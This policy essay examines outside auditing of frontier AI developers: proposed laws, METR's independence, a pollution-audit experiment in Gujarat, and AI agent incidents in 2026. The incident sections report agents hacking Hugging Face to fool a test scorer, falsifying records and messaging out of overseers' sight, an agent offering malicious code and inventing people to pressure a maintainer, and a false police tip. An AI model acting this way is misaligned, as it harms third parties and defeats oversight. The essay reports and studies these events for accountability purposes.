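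Such testing is an outside check, but the administration kept the framework for it confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish it. The groups, which included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer advocates at Public Citizen, warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source labs. Keeping particular weaknesses secret is easy to defend, but withholding the standards is much harder to justify, because without them the public can't tell what it means for a model to have gone through the review.

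Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute approved of keeping the process voluntary, but told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" reviews against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was one such company, since the administration was in a legal fight with it at the time. The concern applies even more strongly to a mandatory review, which a company couldn't refuse.

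Two days after the order, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a much broader proposal, the 269-page Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft for comment before formal introduction. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would have required outside audits of large developers and stopped states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Both provisions would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI, so they could have set rules for the clinic's agent.

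The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its limits on state law are narrower than the draft's. The bill's sponsors say they want clear national rules and duties that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September.

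In the Senate, Warner tried a faster route on 29 September, asking for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill for mandatory safety reviews. A single objection defeats such a request, and the Texas Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Since nobody voted, the defeat doesn't show whether a majority opposed the bill. The White House accord, with its voluntary outside auditors, came out the same day.

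Cruz was open to some legislation on the subject and had been preparing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. A draft from Senate negotiators included a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But the bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

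Warner also has a milder bill, the Secure AI Act (S.5061). It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models at least 21 days before release, but wouldn't let the agency withhold approval or order changes, according to *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The government could therefore learn of a danger in time to warn people, but would need some other power to stop the release.

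Two states have gone further than Congress. One is California, whose Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and their reports on new models must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators would have to disclose that, but the law doesn't require it to hire any.

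New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates duties similar to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Both laws give outsiders more to examine and allow penalties for false statements, but neither requires an outside audit or gives independent evaluators a right to enter the company and check.

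### Licensed private verifiers

Private verifiers would provide that right of access while sparing the government most of the technical work. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in 2019 as "regulatory markets". The government decides what results it wants and licenses private organisations to achieve them. Companies choose and pay a licensed organisation, and the government withdraws the licence of any that does poor work.

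California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have volunteered for certification in return for legal protection. In one version of the bill, if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but victims would have borne part of the losses whenever a verifier had been too lenient. The legislature didn't pass the bill in 2025.

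The federal proposals make verification compulsory for the largest developers, so developers mainly gain the right to stay in business without penalties. Penalties under the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. The FRONTIER Act kept licensed verifiers but changed who must hire one and when a verifier loses its licence.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
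|---|---|---|
| Who grants the licence | The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | The under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Who must hire a verifier | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the verifier judges | Whether the developer obeys the law and whether its protections are adequate | Whether its protections are adequate; another auditor checks whether it follows its own safety plan |
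| What happens if a model the verifier approved proves unsafe | The verifier loses its licence | The same, unless it had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice |

The exception in the last row improves on the June draft, under which a verifier could have lost its licence because a developer ignored a correct warning. The July bill protects the licence of a verifier that reports a problem, which gives the verifier a reason to report early.

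The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether protections are adequate. This goes further than the White House accord, whose auditors need to check only whether controls work as the company intended. Verifiers would also report at least every six months and disclose any important limits on what they could see. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials received it.

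Verifiers would look for catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, including during internal use. A leak of one clinic's patient records would fall far below the threshold. Protections count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. There is no accepted method for weighing benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of a deadly attack, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

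The bill is less clear about what officials could read in the yearly audits. One clause lets the government see the audit report with the developer's redactions, while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they publish in redacted form. If the second clause applied, officials could at least judge the redactions. Anthropic didn't let Byrne's committee do that with METR's study. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification.

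Under the June draft, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, perhaps few organisations would accept the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But a verifier that was merely careless would risk only its licence and its reputation.

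Even if Congress acted promptly, mandatory verification might not begin until a year and a half or more after the FRONTIER Act became law. The bill allows up to 180 days for writing the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Several new generations of models might be in use by then.

### International declarations

Governments have also begun to mention outside checks in international agreements. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

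Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Because the G20 includes the United States and China, an agreement there could weaken the argument that checks help a rival. The compact is still a proposal, and governments have yet to negotiate who would do the checking and what the checkers could see.

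## The case against relying on outside auditors

A law that lets examiners enter a company doesn't ensure that there are examiners who are independent and know what to look for. Most sceptics who make this point want more scrutiny of AI developers, but they doubt that the outsiders now available can provide it. They also fear that a weak check will reassure people more than it should.

### Is METR independent enough?

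When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, he named METR as an example and pointed to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A few days later, Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts people from AI developers. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally have to leave that client's audit to a colleague. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stand aside by that standard. Gyges names no evaluator who went easy on a friend, so the objection shows a risk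 of bias but not an actual case. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would help to settle the matter.

The financial objection concerns METR's ties to AI companies. METR lives on donations, says it has never taken funding from AI companies, and can't accept gifts made by or at the direction of people who work for frontier developers. But it does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces the sources of METR's donations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded the organisation from which METR split off, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million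 from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

In August METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Even if that sum includes the RAND grant, the grant is only about a seventh of it, so METR could survive without the grant, but it could hardly evaluate frontier developers without access to their models. Anthropic says that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes fairly close to meeting the financial part of that standard, but no evaluator that needs a developer's permission to do its work can fully meet the operational part.

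Gyges doubts that METR has even a handful of relevant staff, and concludes that it couldn't even record what Anthropic does. The staffing claim is an exaggeration, since METR's website lists 25 technical staff, though Anthropic employs thousands. But bank examiners don't read every loan either, and a small team can learn a lot from a random sample, though it can't follow up many leads at once.

The lack of authority may be the strongest of Gyges's three objections, though Gyges puts it last and suggests that it matters least. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they prove difficult. METR could hire more people and publish a review of its conflicts, but it can't give itself a right to stay. Anthropic's decision a month later to give up its veto over METR's reports weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. Gyges also accuses Amodei of using the bank comparison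 to sabotage real regulation. The essay offers no evidence of that motive, and Amodei could have made a poor comparison in good faith.

### What METR doesn't claim

METR has conceded much of this. After its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it said in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It described the tests as informal pilots and said it had never meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Its stated priority was to develop the science of evaluation, which others could then use for audits.

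For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

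The companies had no right to approve that report. But METR warns that it didn't design the pilot to provide "robust accountability", and explains why:

- Any company could drop out without the public learning of it, up to the point where it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
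- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies. This supports Gyges on the main point, since it shows that reliance on access can soften a report even without any payment. The right to leave silently is the most damaging item on the list, because the company with the worst results has the most reason to leave, and readers would then see an assessment of only those that remained.

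Some of METR's other work relies heavily on what a company chooses to provide. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and added a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. This gives a useful second opinion on the company's evidence but falls short of an independent investigation.

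METR does sometimes disagree with its hosts, however. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published this while Anthropic controlled its access and could redact non-public information. The finding about rogue deployments was also unflattering to the four companies.

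Supporters of putting evaluators inside the companies can also reply that nobody has to choose between METR and a regulator. METR already advises the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so methods it develops while working at companies' invitation can reach officials with legal powers. The terms also improved a good deal between February and October. Gyges worries that companies will cite the evaluators they invite as a reason not to send in officials. Better contracts for evaluators wouldn't settle whether companies will do this, because that is a political question.

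### Is it too early to audit?

Ajeya Cotra also objects to auditing, although she works at METR and so belongs to the group that Gyges criticises. In Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, where she speaks only for herself, she argues that auditors of loss-of-control risk (the danger that people lose control of AI systems) have almost nothing firm to audit.

An auditor needs a claim precise enough to be true or false, and a method for finding out which. Cotra thinks both are missing. Companies describe their safety in terms too general to verify or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. No one has settled how to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, either. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to do well on such benchmarks. Even a forecast for the next few months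 is unreliable, since AI might suddenly speed up its own development.

Cotra would therefore have outsiders produce evidence before they try to verify anything. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the data as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust the evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement on hard questions. Cotra expects three benefits. Competitors could copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents because sharing details privately is awkward and legally risky. Scientists who gain little from faster AI could help set the standards. Readers could tell whether an evaluator had been thorough or lenient.

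That last benefit would meet part of Gyges's complaint, since an evaluator's friendships matter less when anyone can inspect the evidence. But it is hard to achieve. Even in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra considers a fairly good example, the evaluators described their methods but didn't share their code or the prompts they gave their AI tools. Readers of METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic's research have to rely on the evaluators' judgement, which Cotra wants to avoid.

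The argument is also weaker for narrow claims than for broad ones. Nobody can yet audit the claim that the risk of losing control is acceptably low, but someone with access could check whether a monitor covered every training run in October, or whether any employee overrode a certain kind of alert. Checking whether a vendor's agent ever opened a patient record outside an approved list takes no new science. Cotra doesn't oppose enforcement, and expects that shared technical standards will eventually be necessary across the industry and internationally. The disagreement with people who want audits now is mostly about how many of the important claims are already narrow enough to audit.

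### Independence without a definition

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, accepts auditing but objects that the White House accord calls for independent auditors without defining who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might agree a narrow scope with a friendly firm, get a favourable report and let customers read it as an endorsement of the whole system.

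Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Schellman would benefit from such rules because it already has the accreditation that newer evaluators lack, but the gap in the accord is real. Desai also argues, fairly, that understanding how models behave and examining a company's controls take different skills, so neither kind of expert is automatically fit to assess everything. That applies to Schellman as much as to METR. METR can test a model for deception, but it came from the same community as the people it now assesses. Accountancy firms have decades of rules about conflicts of interest, but much less practice at catching a model that behaves well only during tests.

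### Do paid checkers tell the truth?

Much of this dispute depends on whether an auditor whom a company chooses and pays will report honestly. The best experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed how auditors were chosen and paid.

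Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors caught filing inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work.

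Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

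| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price the two agreed | A central fund raised for the study, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | None until late in the second year, and then with no consequences for the auditor | A random 20% of readings, in unannounced visits |
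| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well readings matched the re-checks |
| Readings truly within the legal limit | About 56% | About 62% |
| Readings the auditors reported as within the limit | About 85% | About 67% |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These colleges never audited plants of this class, so they weren't competing for the auditors' clients. The last two rows come from the colleges' visits to plants in both groups late in the second year.

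Under the old rules, the auditors hid about two in three of the readings that exceeded the limit. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading looks plausible and attracts no attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

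When the same audit firm worked under both sets of rules, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones, so the new rules didn't work by attracting more honest people. Nine firms worked under both sets in the first year and 15 in the second.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group raise the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came at the worst plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator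 usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a reading exceeded ten times the limit but seldom did so for small violations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the reward for accuracy began, which suggests that the reward helped, although they didn't assign it at random. They argue that the parts need each other. If nobody re-checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee and still cheat. If re-checks are the only change, an auditor who needs the plant's business next year still benefits from a reputation for leniency. A 20% re-check rate is a serious deterrent, though, because an auditor who falsified ten visits would have about an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked.

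### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest applies most directly to AI. AIUC-1 and the accord let companies choose their own checkers, as the FRONTIER Act would, so an assessor known to be lenient could win more business. Gujarat also shows that the threat of losing certification may achieve little by itself. The state could already withdraw an auditor's certification, much as the FRONTIER Act would let the government withdraw a verifier's licence. That threat works only if somebody is likely to discover a false report, and in Gujarat the re-checks made discovery likely.

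AI assessors probably won't invent results on the scale seen in Gujarat, because their reputations are worth more. They are more likely to settle for a convenient scope and gentle wording. Credit ratings may be a closer parallel. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

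Re-checking an auditor's measurements works less well when the subject is an AI model. In Gujarat the auditor and the college used the same equipment and procedures, and the legal limit was a number, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. If the auditor's readings were repeatedly far more favourable to the plant than the college's, the auditor was almost certainly cheating. But two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about whether a model is scheming, so a re-check wouldn't show whether one of them had lied. This is another form of Cotra's objection.

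For simpler questions, an audit of an AI agent is easier to repeat than an audit of a factory. A factory's smoke disperses, but a tester can keep an exact copy of an agent and its settings, so a second tester can run the same planted attacks on it a month later. The tests that AIUC-1 requires on unauthorised tool calls would suit this kind of re-check. The second tester shouldn't be a colleague of the first or someone who hopes to sell the vendor something.

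Factories knew the date of each audit and could switch on their filters for the day, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Unannounced visits largely solved this problem for factories, but they wouldn't solve it for a model that can recognise a test from its content.

Also, only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign to plants in the first year. An evaluator needs months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Finally, the factories cut their pollution because an honest report could get them closed, whereas a bad report under the accord carries no penalty beyond embarrassment.

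The experiment is less relevant to METR, which takes no fee. METR depends on the developer for access, and a central fund wouldn't change that. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which auditors get access.

### How financial audit changed after 2002

American accountants faced a version of this argument after the fraud at Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a new private nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may do these audits, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least every three years. The Act also restricted the other services an auditor could sell to a company it audits.

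Congress didn't change the basic arrangement, and public companies still choose and pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, spoke in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but the Act didn't include this requirement. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly, and they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Their own two-year experiment was a rare exception.

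### The available remedies

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient checker | The Gujarat experiment; none of the AI schemes described so far |
| Fees from a common pool | Paying for a good result | The Gujarat experiment, with money raised for the study; METR's donations have a similar effect |
| A fixed term | Dismissal after a bad report, or growing too close to a client | Gujarat's old rules set a maximum of three years; Apollo Research has four months at OpenAI |
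| Disclosure of conflicts and redactions | Hidden bias | METR and Apollo Research, by their own policies |
| Inspection of the checkers | Careless or dishonest work | American financial audit since 2002; re-checks in Gujarat |

Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt, and AI evaluators have taken it up first. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says evaluators should model themselves on larger, well-established industries, and METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Disclosure lets readers give a report less weight, but it doesn't make the report better.

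A fixed term can be either a maximum or a guarantee. A maximum term, like Gujarat's three years, stops a checker from growing too comfortable, but it didn't stop the auditors there from lying. A guaranteed term would protect an evaluator from dismissal after an unwelcome finding, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly promised one. New York's attorney general obtained a similar protection for credit rating agencies in 2008, when they agreed to charge upfront so that an agency could keep its fee even if the client disliked the rating.

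Randomly assigning auditors and paying them from pooled fees has the best evidence but the least industry support. It would be easiest to try on agent products, which have many vendors and several accredited auditors. It would cost more than the present system, as it did in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300. Inspection, in which a second team arrives unannounced and repeats the test, would be simpler to introduce. The FRONTIER Act's licences and ISO/IEC 42006 are steps towards it, but neither provides for such repeat tests.

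Better incentives would make a checker more honest without making the checking any more effective. The people who would leave checks to companies, embed evaluators, sell certificates, pass laws or wait for better science disagree on four further questions:

1. Do outsiders find faults that developers and operators miss?
2. How much can a test establish about what an agent will do later, in other conditions?
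3. Can an examiner trust the records of what an agent did?
4. Will companies that sell agents accept outside checks that nobody forces on them?

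## What outsiders found in the agent incidents of 2026

During 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute interfered with other people's computer systems. All three organisations employ AI safety specialists, but noticed the interference later than they wanted to. The record of who noticed each incident, how long it took and who investigated afterwards is the best evidence so far on whether outsiders find faults that developers and operators miss.

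### METR's warning in May

On 19 May, seven weeks before the largest of these incidents began, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on the danger of rogue deployments inside four AI developers. Its evidence included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. Redactions removed some interesting supporting detail from that version.

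METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. An agent that lacks any one of the three is unlikely to succeed. METR drew on its own tests, information from the companies, and the results of an attack it made on Anthropic's monitors in March at an Anthropic employee's suggestion. It found that agents could plausibly start only small rogue deployments, and it expected these to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

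In July, hundreds of agents pursued a project of their own for days, which broadly supported the warning. But METR's evidence covered only 16 February to 16 March, and OpenAI later said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so nobody could have used the report to find those agents. The report gave the companies a reason to watch their internal runs more closely, but OpenAI still left some of them unmonitored.

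### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, established that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 hostile actions dated 9 to 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of the company's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, so Hugging Face shut them out before OpenAI had them under control.

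On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in and gave them to the investigators. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators noted in draft reports that their data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board.

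To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, though many of the transcripts had small gaps. If they had not objected, the published findings would have relied on a much smaller sample that OpenAI had chosen.

The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly to read the transcripts. They had little choice but to use AI, because one person reading eight hours a day would need about 65 years to get through 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each, which is a cautious guess at their length. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent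 it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

Their findings changed the public account in two ways, starting with the number of agents involved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had thought one or two agents carried out the attack.

The other correction concerned why the agents broke in. Wijk and colleagues found that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder had reported in July, based on OpenAI's disclosure, that they wanted to steal solutions to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, a fault that ExploitGym estimates affects 30–40% of its targets. A company can guard a test's answers better against theft, but any automatically scored test with a faulty task could provoke agents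 to try to fool the scorer.

The agents also worked on disguising what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. Platformer reports that the investigators' automated search found only three to six agents that briefly considered alerting humans to the hacking.

It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI would have found alone. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out on 26 August, the same day as the outside findings (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its own analysis, and it hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. It had already been correcting its public account before the report came out. One update added that agents had made limited use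 of four accounts on outside services (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). OpenAI would probably have worked out the number of agents eventually, but it is less certain that it would have published as much detail about their attempts to falsify records.

### What OpenAI kept out of scope

METR had proposed a procedure for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. It wanted companies to log cases where agents clearly violated people's intentions, and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. The proposal set out the questions an outside investigator should answer, the access this might require and how to share the findings.

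OpenAI agreed to seven questions. Six resembled questions in the proposal, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed. That was worth asking, and the impossible tasks show that it had. But the agreement left out three of METR's own topics:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
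- whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it

These topics bear most on whether it will happen again. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The only public account of why nobody stopped the agents therefore comes from OpenAI, although outsiders have described in detail what the agents did.

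OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to the system that carried the messages, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Those limits are reasonable for a study of one attack, but several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators could only mention this in a footnote.

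Nine days after the investigators published, Reuters reported that in May OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps", according to Reuters, as quoted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) says they had known for "many months", which is hard to reconcile with the dates, since the agents were editing the site in late May and Moody wrote in early September. It isn't clear whether OpenAI already knew about the website when it agreed the scope of the investigation. The investigators had been told of the habit but had no mandate to follow it up, and the public learned of the incident from journalists.

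The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. For commercial reasons, OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had over a hundred.

### The British institute's own test

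In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber-misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

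This had been going on since 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it ended every run within an hour of the alert. The team found the traffic through general security monitoring because AISI wasn't monitoring the test itself. AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the task was set up correctly.

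The case supports both sides of the argument about outside checks. AISI is independent of Anthropic, and its test revealed a degree of deception towards real people that AISI had never seen before. But AISI was also the operator, and the way it ran the test exposed strangers to the attack. Its independence from Anthropic did not protect the maintainer. Although AISI is a government body with no product to sell, it made the same kind of mistake as the developers by letting a more capable model run under old precautions.

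AISI was faster and more open than the developers. It contained the problem the day it noticed it, published its account within a month, began searching its earlier tests for similar behaviour, and arranged for METR to review the incident independently. It has since required testers to justify internet access, and is adding monitors that can block actions during a test.

In July AISI couldn't say whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. It later replayed the scenario and reported the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the same model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. This weakens the explanation that the model attacked because it thought it was playing a game.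 Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

The same month, Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's criticism of its own model is fairly credible because the company could have blamed the missing filters and the open internet connection instead.

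### Claude on other people's websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

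In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

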